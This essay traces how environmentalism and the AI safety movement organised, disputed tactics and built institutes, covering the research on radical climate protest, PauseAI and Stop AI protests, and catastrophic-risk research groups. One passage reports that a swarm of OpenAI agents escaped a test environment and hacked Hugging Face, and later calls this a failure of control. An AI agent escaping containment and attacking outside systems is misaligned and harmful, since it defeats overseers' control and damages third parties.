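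The version of Climate Action Network's *CAN Charter* (2021) that members adopted in March 2021 requires consensus for an international position, but members count this as reached if only a small minority disagrees. A dissenting member that took part in the discussion can ask for a footnote recording its objection. National and regional networks, which CAN calls nodes, can each block a statement by formally disagreeing with it. Nodes raise their own money and can publish their own statements, as long as these don't contradict CAN's positions. The veto protects a small network in a poor country from large American and European groups, but it must also make bold statements harder to agree on.

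These rules didn't prevent a deeper split. At the Bali climate conference in 2007, activists from campaigns on trade and development challenged CAN's established members over tactics and substance, and the argument became personal. Some of the challengers formed a rival coalition, Climate Justice Now! (2007), whose founding statement rejected carbon offsetting and carbon trading for forests as "false solutions". Many CAN members had also disliked such schemes but had ended up working on the technical details to make them stricter. World Rainforest Movement's *Coalition created to intensify actions to prevent and respond to climate change* lists Friends of the Earth International among the new coalition's members. Friends of the Earth International and a few of its national organisations left CAN shortly after CAN's summit on equity in India in late 2008.

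Hans Verolme, a contributor to CAN's history, thought the dispute had eventually deepened the network's positions and that the groups which left had become less visible in the United Nations process. But he was judging them by the forum in which CAN specialises, and they had wanted a different kind of politics. The network's own approach was also open to doubt by then. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *NGOs and Climate Crisis* (2011) reports that after the Copenhagen summit of 2009, the director of a German forum of campaign groups urged them to ask how far they had contributed to its poor result.

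### Do disruptive groups help or harm the others?

The public calls both environmental lawyers and activists who throw soup at paintings environmentalists, even if the two never meet. The radical flank effect, in which a movement's radicals change support for its moderates, therefore matters to any movement whose groups share a name. Researchers have tested it mostly on climate protest.

In the best-known experiments, reported in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022), 2,772 people read descriptions of campaign groups online. The first experiment was about animal rights and the second about climate change. In the climate experiment, everybody first read about an invented group called Climate Action Today. Some participants read that it held peaceful marches and teach-ins, and others that its activists damaged the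 property of fossil fuel companies and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars. The researchers also varied the group's aim, which was either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over fifteen years or to end all fossil fuel use within one. Everybody then read the same description of a second, moderate group.

People who had read about the violent tactics supported the moderate group more than the rest did (73.2 against 69.3 on average) and identified with it more (59.0 against 53.8). Apparently the moderate group looked more reasonable by contrast. Only extreme tactics had this effect; an extreme aim made no difference. The gain in support was small, about a seventh of a standard deviation, and Simpson and colleagues concede that their design favoured it because participants read about the two groups in quick succession. Opponents of a movement also often claim that its moderate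 and extreme groups are really the same, but participants heard no such claim from a hostile politician or newspaper.

Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024), in *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations*, looked for the effect outside the laboratory. They surveyed 1,415 people before and after a week in November 2022 when the British group Just Stop Oil tried to block the M25, the motorway around London. Support for Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, according to an early write-up, *Radical tactics can increase support for more moderate groups*, and people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to have warmed to Friends of the Earth. But the survey had no comparison group that missed the protests. People who began to follow climate news for another reason might have become both more aware of Just Stop Oil and fonder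 of Friends of the Earth. Brent Simpson worked on both studies, so they are not fully independent.

Later results are less encouraging for the radicals. The preprint *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* describes a preregistered experiment in which a representative sample of 8,001 French citizens read about a peaceful march, the occupation of an office building, a blockade of public transport or damage to infrastructure. The more extreme the action, the more it reduced support for the group, willingness to join the climate movement and support for climate policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies. It did not increase support for a more moderate group. *The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, reports mixed results from two experiments with invented newspaper articles. In the British experiment (485 people), the presence of radicals raised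 support for the moderates, while in the American one (455 people) it only lowered support for the radicals.

Other studies have found that disruption reduces support only for the activists involved. Nylund and colleagues compared how 178 Australian students and 511 people in Britain responded to descriptions of peaceful rallies and of blockades and graffiti. The disruptive activists lost support, but the researchers found no evidence that the wider movement or the cause did (reported in Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests*, 2025). Joly, of the Free University of Berlin, similarly found in an experiment on mass obstruction that people disliked the tactic, but their support for the activists' goals didn't change significantly. Small losses are easy to miss in small samples, though, and the French experiment had more than ten times as many participants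 as Nylund's two studies combined.

Experiments of this kind measure a first reaction, whereas newspaper readers may hear about the same protesters for years. *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes* (Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,376 articles and 225,121 reader comments from German news outlets. The researchers used a language model, checked against human coders, to rate how favourable each text was to Fridays for Future, the school strike movement. They then tested whether coverage of Last Generation, a group known for blocking roads, improved these ratings more than coverage of Fridays for Future itself. Over thirty days it did so in articles and in comments at left-leaning outlets, while comments at right-leaning outlets became more hostile. Over longer periods the gains vanished, and comments at left-leaning outlets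 showed a loss. An average can hide this polarisation because groups of readers may move in opposite directions.

Just Stop Oil ended its disruptive protests in March 2025, claiming to have won its demand for an end to new oil and gas licences in the North Sea. *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil’s civil disobedience* (Berglund, Davis and Finnerty, 2026) found that the group had received far more press coverage than Greenpeace or Friends of the Earth. Much of the coverage was about crime and disorder, and a news database classified almost as many of the articles under tennis as under climate change. The authors conclude that the group made licensing more prominent and did not turn the public against Britain's plan for net zero emissions, but they call its effect on support for the climate movement ambiguous.

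Disruptive protest reliably gets a group noticed and makes it unpopular. Any benefit to moderates is small and probably short-lived. An organisation that adopts a broad name risks sharing some of that unpopularity, because it can't stop people who block motorways from using the same name.

### The dispute over nuclear power

Many conservationists at first welcomed nuclear power because reactors did not require dams in wild valleys. In 1966 the Sierra Club's directors accepted a nuclear station at Diablo Canyon in California in exchange for saving a stretch of sand dunes. David Brower, the club's executive director, came to oppose the deal and was forced out in 1969, partly for that reason. He then founded Friends of the Earth, which campaigned against nuclear power from early on. By 1974 the Sierra Club had also turned against new reactors. Campaigners objected to the risk of accidents, the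 lack of a permanent store for waste, and the links between civil reactors and nuclear weapons, and hardly anyone was yet comparing reactors with coal on climate grounds.

Critics say that the movement failed to revise its view when that comparison became urgent. Reactors emit almost no carbon dioxide while running, and air pollution from coal kills far more people per unit of electricity than nuclear power does, even counting Chernobyl. Germany nevertheless closed its last three reactors in April 2023 while it was still burning coal. CAN exists to prevent dangerous climate change, but its 2021 charter lists "promoting a nuclear free future" among the network's strategies. Organisations that apply to join must agree to respect the charter, which would be awkward for a campaign group that regards reactors as essential to cutting emissions.

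Environmentalists who still oppose nuclear power have a reasonable case against new reactors. The two most recent at Vogtle, in the US state of Georgia, came into service about seven years late and cost more than twice the original estimate. Wind and solar power became much cheaper in the meantime, so spending the same money on them might cut emissions sooner. The problems of waste and weapons also remain. It is hard to say how much the protesters did to stop nuclear power, since high costs and slower growth in electricity demand would have ended many projects anyway.

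That answer is much weaker for existing reactors, because their owners have already paid to build them, so the case against the movement is strongest here. But environmentalists disagree about nuclear power. The Finnish Greens accepted it in 2022, and well-known climate scientists such as James Hansen have long argued for it. Where opposition has lasted, one likely reason is that it was part of why people joined. Greenpeace began with a protest against nuclear testing, and the German Greens grew partly out of protests against reactors. A policy is harder to give up when it is part of how an organisation sees itself, and a consensus rule makes any shared position harder to reverse.

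### Would AI safety go the same way?

In a 2023 online debate over whether to pause AI development, Richard Ngo used environmentalism as a warning. Ngo was then a researcher at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and disclosed this conflict of interest at a reader's suggestion. He described two possible futures for AI safety. In one, its members know more about the latest systems than anybody else, so clever young researchers want to join them and governments can turn to competent people when the public demands regulation. In the other, AI safety comes to resemble environmentalism, reaching more people but alienating many of the experts it needs. He said that a friend in machine learning had been called "worse than Hitler" in AI safety circles.

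Ngo's main concern was that activists would block technical research on making AI safe, just as, in his view, environmentalists often block some of the most valuable work on climate change, including nuclear energy. Some activists already dismissed efforts to understand the inner workings of AI models as a way for companies to look responsible. He admitted that he had caricatured both futures, and he thought public advocacy for strong rules could still be valuable. In a later talk, *Third-wave AI safety needs sociopolitical thinking* (Ngo 2025), he said he could picture AI safety causing harms similar to those of environmentalism.

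A former organiser of Fridays for Future protests replied that this was not the movement they remembered. The organiser said that activists and climate scientists had presented a united front, and that the strikers' slogan was "listen to the science". They cited a survey in which Fridays for Future activists overwhelmingly said they took their goals from scientific knowledge, and credited climate advocacy with helping to fund solar energy and speed up governments' commitments. But the organiser agreed with Ngo about nuclear power, and was embarrassed by how many activists had opposed it. Ngo answered that the right comparison was with an oil executive who wanted to learn how to reduce the company's emissions. He expected climate activists to receive such a person coldly.

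Ngo and the organiser were partly talking about different experts. Climate scientists mostly share the activists' alarm, so climate activists find it easy to "listen to the science". They find it harder when the experts are nuclear engineers who recommend something they dislike. Many of the people who know most about advanced AI work for the companies that activists want to restrain, which makes Ngo's worry more plausible for AI than the organiser's experience would suggest. Still, he offered anecdotes about rudeness, and neither of them had figures on how many researchers activists had driven away. Another participant countered that a small expert community might make steady progress and still be too slow, while a mass movement might win legislation and huge public investment, as climate campaigners did for clean energy. Ngo accepted that the campaigners had done well on renewables, but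 thought money would speed up safety research much less because progress in it is harder to measure.

### Why the name has lasted

Environmentalism has survived its quarrels partly because no organization controls who can use the name. Friends of the Earth International could leave Climate Action Network without leaving environmentalism, and a supporter of nuclear power can join a different group. Members of a coalition have to agree on its statements, but people can share an identity while disagreeing about a great deal. They can even drop one of the movement's original causes, as most environmental groups did when they stopped campaigning on population. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted in *The Population Bomb*, written with the Sierra Club's encouragement, that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. Famine on that scale did not come, and governments that tried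 to force down birth rates did great harm.

The causes that remained often had a common target. A coal-fired power station damages lungs, rivers and the climate, so people with different concerns can all want to close it, and they can complain to the same agency and sue under the same laws. These ties keep people working together even when they don't much like each other, and a new name alone can't create them.

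Environmentalism also had members before it had a name. When Nelson proposed his teach-in, the conservation societies already had hundreds of thousands of subscribers, as well as magazines, local branches and staff. Through Earth Day, these people and millions of newcomers learned that they belonged to a larger movement. Organisers of a general movement against catastrophic risks could approach people who already campaign on the climate or nuclear weapons, but there is no mass membership to recruit among people who worry about engineered viruses or volcanic winters.

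## How did AI safety become a movement?

AI safety also started without a mass membership. For most of its first twenty years, it consisted of a few research groups, some rich donors and the readers of a blog, and hardly any of them considered street protests. Protest groups formed only in 2023. By then, people from the same small circle had founded or funded several of the companies whose offices these groups now picket.

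### Researchers, donors and founders

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer, founded the oldest of the research groups in 2000, and it later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to Campos and Schiff's *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, MIRI at first hoped to speed up the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as an AI more capable than humans at any cognitive task. Its staff then realised that AGI might wipe out humanity, and in 2005 they began working to reduce that danger.

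That year Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford to study existential risks in general, so AI safety had an early home inside a cross-risk organisation. Bostrom talked with MIRI's members on mailing lists for more than a decade before he published his bestseller *Superintelligence* in 2014. Meanwhile Yudkowsky's essays attracted a community of "rationalists" around the blog LessWrong. Effective altruists joined them in growing numbers during the 2010s and brought much more money.

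The network had links to the AI industry almost from the start, and people who feared advanced AI helped to create three of the companies that now lead in building it. Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to MIRI's main donor, Peter Thiel, who became the company's first investor. In 2015 Elon Musk gave 10 million dollars to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit working on AI and other catastrophic risks. He, Thiel, Sam Altman and others also pledged a billion dollars to OpenAI, then a nonprofit that meant to build AGI for everyone's benefit. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano each led OpenAI's safety team for a time. Amodei then left to start a competitor, Anthropic, and Christiano left to start a research nonprofit.

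Most of the philanthropic money came from Open Philanthropy, which had considered in 2014 whether to work on single risks or on all of them. Campos and Schiff estimate that its grants for AI safety had reached 330 million dollars by 2023. It funded MIRI, Bostrom's institute, conferences, fellowships, independent researchers and new organisations. Its most disputed grant was 30 million dollars to OpenAI. Critics say the money helped OpenAI speed up a dangerous race. Defenders answer that OpenAI would soon have raised the same sum elsewhere, and that the grant gave Open Philanthropy some influence over safety.

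### How the parts work together

AI safety has no equivalent of Climate Action Network, which has a charter and rules for reaching a common position. Safety teams inside the companies study how AI models work and test them for dangerous abilities, but their employers decide what to release. Nonprofits such as METR, which grew out of Christiano's organisation, test models from outside. Campaigners can use their findings. For example, IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest Over 'Terrifying' Prospect of AI* mentions a METR report that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's own research. Policy groups turn such findings into proposals for legislators.

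Training programmes supply people to all of these. MATS, one of the best known, pairs newcomers with experienced researchers for several months. It trains people only for AI safety, although it began under the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, which covered several risks. Universities offered no degree in AI safety when the field was forming, so funders had to back people without the usual credentials, and a fellowship or a well-received post on LessWrong could start a career.

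A few grantmakers, a few websites and people who change jobs therefore do much of the coordinating that a formal coalition would do in other movements. This helps new organisations find staff and money quickly, but it also spreads the same assumptions throughout the field. Campos and Schiff quote the criticism that AI safety is a "near-monoculture", and many insiders agree. In a survey from about 2024, described in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, 17 prominent experts named the field's big mistakes. Their main complaints were overly theoretical argument and insularity. One of them, Daniel Filan of METR, compared the field's record to a world in which people worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies.

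The members' deepest disagreement is over whether the companies are allies. It comes largely from two technical questions, how suddenly AI will improve and how hard its safety problems are. Amodei and Christiano expected gradual improvement and thought the problems could be solved, in which case it makes sense to work with the newest models and learn along the way. MIRI's leaders expected a sudden leap in ability and thought the problems were so hard that they might not be solved in time. In their view, a safety team at a leading company does little good and may do harm. Environmentalists can settle some of their disputes by taking measurements from a river, but nobody can measure the chance of an AI catastrophe in that way. Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong, closed one of its main programmes because of serious doubts about whether it had done more good than harm.

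### The letters of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and millions of people tried a capable AI system for the first time. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio were among the first signatories, and the letter eventually collected more than 30,000 signatures. No leading laboratory paused, and Musk launched an AI company, xAI, within months.

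Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies much of modern AI, left Google in spring 2023 to speak freely about the technology's dangers. In May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority "alongside other societal-scale ...". The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic all signed it. The signatories cited pandemics and nuclear war to show how serious the risk from AI was, and did not propose a campaign against all three.

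These letters turned a technical worry into a public demand with famous supporters, but they did not create a movement, because signatories had nothing more to do after signing.

### PauseAI and Stop AI

According to Shaastra, Joep Meindertsma, an engineer in Utrecht, began in 2023 to bring together people online who wanted an international pause in AI development, and the group became PauseAI. In May 2024 it announced protests in 14 cities before an AI summit in Seoul. About 20 people came to the one in London, according to ReadWrite's *'Pause AI' protestors are fighting to put AI development on hold* (2024). Holly Elmore, who runs the separate organisation PauseAI US, has suggested that turnouts like this are small because people who understand AI safety tend not to like protesting.

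PauseAI doesn't allow its members to break the law, and one of its leaders told reporters in 2024 that they wanted PauseAI to be the "moderate base" for other groups. Some members wanted to go further. Guido Reichstadter, who had already gone on hunger strike over the climate, met Sam Kirchner through PauseAI. According to Morgan (2026), they bonded over civil resistance and helped found Stop AI, which demands a permanent international ban on AGI and anything more capable. Its members blocked the doors of OpenAI's headquarters or chained them shut. They welcomed prosecution because a trial would let them present the danger of extinction to a jury.

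The antinuclear movement of the 1950s had a similar pair of organisations, SANE and the Committee for Non-violent Action, but they had agreed to divide the work. PauseAI's leaders think civil disobedience does damage. Maxime Fournes, who heads PauseAI Global, calls it "extremely counterproductive" and expects it to provoke an "immune response" from the public, which AI companies could use to dismiss all their critics as criminals. Research on climate protest gives his view some support, but the research group Social Change Lab credits Insulate Britain's road blockades with raising the profile of home insulation and helping moderate groups win policy changes, even though the public disliked the blockades.

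In the autumn of 2025, Stop AI's members elected a new leader, who wanted to talk about more than human extinction because he thought very frightened people shut down. Kirchner walked out of a planning meeting in November, apparently because he thought the group was giving up its radical message. That month OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over a threat that, according to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, a senior member of Stop AI had purportedly made. Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned violence.

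On 10 April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters. He had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over the previous two years. PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". PauseAI can hold its members to rules of conduct, but it can't control everyone who reads its public forum.

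People still dispute whether talk of extinction leads to violence. One critic told Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) that apocalyptic language can radicalise anxious young followers even when nobody calls for an attack. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism, warned against confusing people who want regulation with people who want to destroy machines. Transformer points out that decades of dire climate warnings have not led to the attacks on oil executives that one might expect if such warnings reliably made people violent. That is a fair reply, and peaceful organising may also give angry people a better outlet. But one person acting alone can throw a petrol bomb, and campaigners can at least avoid making that sound reasonable. The Center for AI Safety parted with its new director of public engagement, John Sherman, after just over two weeks, when clips emerged of him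 saying that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. He said he regretted his words.

### Quiet influence or public pressure?

Most AI safety organisations have preferred to work through experts, officials and company staff. Transformer lists several results of this approach: President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, the British AI Security Institute, which hired specialists from leading companies to test models, and the testing and transparency rules in the European Union's AI Act. Safety researchers inside the companies also won a larger share of computing power for their work. Officials who need to know whether a model could help someone build a weapon will ask people who can test it, and those people need the companies' cooperation.

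Anton Leicht, a researcher who opposes building a popular movement, thinks the field's main assets are its experts' credibility and the public's broad if vague support for regulation, and that a badly run movement could lose both. He also expects a popular movement to focus on data centres and child safety, so politicians would satisfy it on those subjects and leave extinction out of the law. Minh Nguyen, who moved from climate activism to AI safety, fears that people who understand AI poorly would overwhelm any alliance, and cites arguments about data centres' water use as an example. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US favours mass campaigning, but says it is essential that AI not become a partisan issue, as climate change did in the United States.

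Supporters of public pressure reply that the insiders' successes didn't last. President Trump cancelled Biden's order, and the European Union began weakening and delaying parts of its act. A rule is easy to repeal if few voters would notice. The industry has also entered electoral politics. Leading the Future, a network of political funds that backs candidates friendly to AI, claims to have raised 140 million dollars, more than two-fifths of what Open Philanthropy had given to AI safety up to 2023. Organised voters might be able to counter that kind of money in a way that experts can't. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First expects Congress to pass AI legislation sooner or later, and thinks the constituencies that get involved will shape it.

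They also argue that insiders have divided loyalties. An employee who helps a company look careful may also be helping it move faster, and often owns its shares. PauseAI's da Rui and Fournes call movement-building "badly neglected" and argue that public support could make all the quieter governance work more likely to succeed. Some of the most committed insiders have come to agree. MIRI's leaders treated public persuasion as a distraction for decades, but by 2026 Yudkowsky was meeting Senator Bernie Sanders and the institute's president, Nate Soares, was speaking at a street protest. Jeffrey Ladish, who founded the research nonprofit Palisade, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that research was now plentiful and the field needed people to explain it to the public.

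Both sides can find support in opinion polls. In Britain, 72% of people told the Ada Lovelace Institute that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in 2023. Yet a 2025 poll by Seismic found that extinction came last among the public's worries about AI in every demographic group. Leicht can take the Seismic result as proof that a popular movement would drop the subject of extinction, and his opponents can take it as proof that the subject needs allies to get into a bill at all.

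Quiet influence has been more effective than protest at getting rules written, but it has a poor record of protecting them. Few if any laws can be traced to AI protests, although the protests are only a few years old. Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK often cites the British campaign against the slave trade, which successfully combined lobbying in Parliament with wide public support. But that campaign took twenty years to end the trade, and many people in AI safety doubt that they have five years.

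### From sign-ups to protests

In February 2026 PauseAI and Pull the Plug, a new British group concerned mainly with AI's present harms, marched past technology companies' offices in London. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* put the crowd at about 300 at its peak, compared with a few dozen at a PauseAI protest the previous summer. According to PauseAI UK's *PauseAI x Pull the Plug*, the marchers wanted every AI company's chief executive to publicly support a pause in principle, on condition that all their competitors paused too and independent auditors checked. Like Forsberg's freeze, this demand asked for the same restraint from every side. But it asked only for a statement of conditional support, which is a difficult demand to rally a large crowd around.

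In July employees of AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter on the pace of development. The same month a swarm of OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced that he had left Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

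PauseAI grew quickly after each of these shocks. New volunteers doubled to about 100 a week after the Hugging Face attack, then reached 681 in the week of Coxon's warning, according to an October Guardian report that the Argentine website Formosa Deportiva republished and Srednja.hr's *Mladi žele stati na kraju umjetnoj inteligenciji* summarised in Croatian. The report describes the increase over August and September as fourfold, so 681 was probably a temporary peak. By then, PauseAI had groups in 17 countries.

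On 20 October a "National Walkout to Freeze AI" took place across the United States. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists 18 partner groups, most from outside AI safety, including a nurses' union and the climate group Sunrise Movement. According to an AFP report in Zougla's *Σαν Φρανσίσκο* (2026), about 150 people gathered outside OpenAI's headquarters on 14 November to call for a US-China treaty banning superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities. The organisers had announced rallies in about 20 cities.

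Five days later Anthropic's shares began trading, and more than 100 people protested outside its offices. Coxon and the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo joined them in calling for a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design more capable successors. Stop AI then blocked the entrance, and police arrested about four people. Late in the month hundreds joined another PauseAI march in London, which Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* covered. On 2 December, Elliot Callender, 22, was on the tenth day of a hunger strike outside Anthropic. Tom's Hardware's *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ* had reported a week earlier that he wanted the company to stop work on recursive self-improvement and spend its money lobbying for a treaty.

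Crowds have grown much less than sign-ups. Stop the AI Race drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people in San Francisco in March. Its November rally there was about the same size, even though the Hugging Face attack and Coxon's resignation happened in between. New volunteers may write to politicians or hand out leaflets instead of marching. Still, these crowds are tiny compared with the 1982 Freeze rally, and AI safety is far from being a mass movement.

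Pho (2026), in *From hunger strikes to human barricades*, sees a gap between how urgent AI safety advocates say the danger is and how open they are to drastic measures. Someone who expects a catastrophe within five years and thinks blockades alienate the public has an especially strong reason to avoid them, so the gap need not be hypocrisy.

### How well do the theories fit?

McCarthy and Zald's account fits the movement's first twenty years very well. Donors, careers and organisations came long before any popular grievance, and most supporters gave money or time for the sake of people in general. McCarthy and Zald didn't anticipate how much of the money would come from the industry the movement wants to restrain. An anonymous AI worker funds Pull the Plug, and Coxon has promised the proceeds of his OpenAI shares to safety organisations, so campaigns against AI companies may have more money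 if those companies prosper.

Meyer's theory that experts turn to the public when they lose the argument among insiders also fits MIRI's change of course and Coxon, who told AFP that AI risk is now "a political problem, not a technical problem" (Boursorama's *"Dingue" de voir l'IA aux mains de géants privés* (2026), in French). But Meyer's dissidents faced officials who played down the danger, whereas AI company executives signed the 2023 statement on extinction, and Anthropic told investors before its flotation that advanced AI could pose "existential risks to humanity".

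Oil companies spent years denying climate change, so activists had to prove the problem existed before they could argue about remedies. AI campaigners can quote AI companies' own warnings. But executives who agree that AI is dangerous are harder to oppose. They can claim to share protesters' aims, as Reagan did with the anti-nuclear movement. They can also offer well-paid jobs working on the problem to worried young researchers, some of whom would otherwise have become the companies' best-informed critics.

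The sign-up figures don't fit the usual picture of a focusing event. The Hugging Face attack was a real failure of control with a victim, but far more people volunteered in the week one employee resigned. Perhaps a frightened insider is easier to understand than a security breach. The attack may also have prepared people to believe him, or the protests PauseAI held in three cities that week may have brought in many of the recruits. Coxon's announcement meets Birkland's requirement that the public learn of the event all at once, although it revealed his and his colleagues' fears rather than a new danger.

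*Go Mobilize*, an earlier comparison of AI protest with the protests against genetically modified crops, identified a lack of political allies as the main obstacle to AI protest. Sanders's support has eased that problem, and Trump may also have helped, as McAdam's work on threats would suggest. When Trump said in the autumn that he wanted AI companies to "self-police", he gave campaigners a simple reason not to leave the matter to the government.

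Framing is still the movement's weak point. Campaigners broadly agree that companies are racing to build something they can't control, but disagree about whether to ask for a conditional pause, a permanent ban on AGI, a ban on recursive self-improvement or a treaty. Members of the public often have other worries. When Miller handed out leaflets at a London Underground station in the autumn, passers-by talked to him about declining thinking skills in schools and sloppy work in offices. Those who brought up the end of the world were mostly younger.

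## What has the cross-risk field built so far?

While AI safety grew into a movement, the organisations that study catastrophic risks in general stayed small. In early 2014 Open Philanthropy listed seven of them and put their combined budgets at a few million dollars a year. The two largest, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) and MIRI, each had a budget of about $1.1 million. Because MIRI worked on AI, the total overstated spending on catastrophic risk in general. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge had a board of directors and one employee.

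The Skoll Global Threats Fund, which belonged to eBay's first president, Jeff Skoll, gave away more than that on its own, with grants of roughly 10 million dollars in 2011. Most of the money went to work on climate change, but the fund also supported work on nuclear weapons and pandemics.

### The Oxford institute

FHI opened in 2005 as a three-year project. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, recalls that in the early years it had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, and that they sometimes took on less relevant work to pay the bills. The European Union funded their first major project, on the ethics of enhancing human abilities. In 2008 FHI held a conference on global catastrophic risk, which Sandberg considers a milestone in building an academic community around the subject. The following year Bostrom began a book on existential risk. Its chapter on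 AI grew into *Superintelligence*, and AI became one of the institute's main subjects.

FHI's researchers looked for important questions that other academics were ignoring, tried to show that progress was possible, and then left the subject to others. This tended to produce specialists. The AI governance team, which started in 2017, became FHI's largest and left the university in 2021 to escape the Philosophy Faculty's bureaucracy.

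In its first decade FHI raised a little over 4 million pounds from the Oxford Martin School, an insurance company and private donors. In 2018 Open Philanthropy gave it 13.3 million pounds in a single grant. Around 40 people worked there just before the pandemic. In 2020 the faculty froze the institute's fundraising and hiring, and much of the Open Philanthropy grant went unspent. One administrator worked out that it had taken 308 emails to get a small grant into FHI's account after both the funder and the university had approved it.

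The faculty decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024. In *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, Ough quotes FHI's closing statement, which gave "increasing administrative headwinds" as the reason. Sandberg worked at FHI for most of its existence, and the faculty's officials would probably give a different account. But he admits that the staff neglected university politics and several times misjudged how their messages would sound to colleagues elsewhere in Oxford.

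In the closing statement, the Future of Humanity Institute also claimed to have inspired a "vibrant ecosystem" of organisations, and said that AI companies, government agencies and nonprofits now worked on its questions. This is largely fair, at least for AI. Sandberg adds that many of the successors have different goals from the institute's, and some of the best-known ones work on only one risk.

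### The other institutes

FHI's administrator, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, became the founding executive director of CSER in Cambridge. CSER once had a single employee but has clearly grown, since its staff includes three of the nine people who wrote Jehn and colleagues' review of the field. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, which Seth Baum and colleagues founded in the United States, is small but has published a great deal. Baum and David Denkenberger have written more of the field's documents than anyone else. Denkenberger's organisation, the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, studies how people could eat after a nuclear war or a huge volcanic eruption.

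The Global Challenges Foundation in Stockholm is more interested in how countries govern shared dangers. Its *Global catastrophic risk 2024* (2024) argued for immediate practical steps, such as supporting the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, and for much more ambitious thinking about global institutions. Half of the six subjects in its *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2026) are environmental: Earth system stability, catastrophic climate change and ecological collapse. The others are weapons of mass destruction, asteroids, and AI in military decision-making. According to Future Earth's *Global Catastrophic Risk Threatens Earth’s Stability, New Report Warns*, the foundation's authors have included the climate scientist Johan Rockström and the ecologist David Obura. A newcomer would get a very different idea of the field in Stockholm than in Oxford.

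Some older organisations have widened their scope. Scientists who had worked on the atomic bomb founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1945, and two years later it introduced the Doomsday Clock to show how close the world was to nuclear disaster. In 2007 the *Bulletin*'s experts began to consider climate change when setting the clock, and they have since added biological threats and AI. The *Bulletin* already had readers and a symbol that newspapers report on every January, which a new organisation would have needed decades to acquire. It may therefore have done more than any of the institutes to present these dangers to the public as a group.

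### What the publications show

When Jehn and colleagues grouped the field's documents by shared references, they gave less weight to works that many documents cite:

$$s_{ij} = \sum_{r \in R_i \cap R_j} \frac{1}{c_r}$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the strength of the link between documents $i$ and $j$, $R_i$ is the list of works that document $i$ cites, and $c_r$ is the number of times work $r$ is cited across the whole collection. If 200 documents cite Bostrom's 2002 article, it adds only 1/200 to the link between any two of them. If only two documents cite an obscure study of volcanic ash, it adds 1/2 to their link. The researchers also read titles and abstracts to remove unrelated clusters, including some in which "existential risk" meant the danger an illness poses to one person.

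About half of the 3,437 documents had no real connection to the main group, partly because the catalogue is missing some reference lists. The final review drew on 1,105 documents. Around a quarter of each year's publications are about AI, with climate change a close second.

Nuclear war has no cluster of its own, even though fear of nuclear weapons gave rise to the subject. Nuclear specialists had been publishing for decades before anybody wrote about "global catastrophic risk", and they mostly still don't use the term. Ecological collapse is also largely missing, probably for the same reason. In another count, cited by Jehn and colleagues, nuclear war made up 69% of the mentions of existential hazards in the United Nations digital library.

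Jehn's search for two phrases misses a lot of work, including his own study of how seaweed could feed people after a nuclear war, which contains neither phrase. Much of the technical work on AI safety appears on internet forums instead of in journals, so AI's real share is probably higher than a quarter.

The field's membership is narrow. Authors in the United States and Britain produce around 60% of the publications. About three-quarters of the authors are men, judging by first names, as are the ten most prolific. A small group writes most of the documents on food security and on the field's basic concepts. No journal covers the whole subject, and nearly all the conferences take place in Britain or the United States.

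Open Philanthropy paid for the review, and several of the people who wrote it work at the institutes it covers. Its data and code are public, so anyone can check the counts. Its conclusion that the field is now "firmly established" is easier to doubt, because many of the documents mention catastrophic risk only as a side issue.

### Laws and official reports

The field's clearest political result is the US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022. Pielke (2024) notes in *Global Existential Risks* that it had support from both parties. The first assessment under the act was due in December 2023 and came out about ten months late. Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation that does much of its work for the government, wrote the assessment for the Department of Homeland Security, but it does not represent the department's official opinion.

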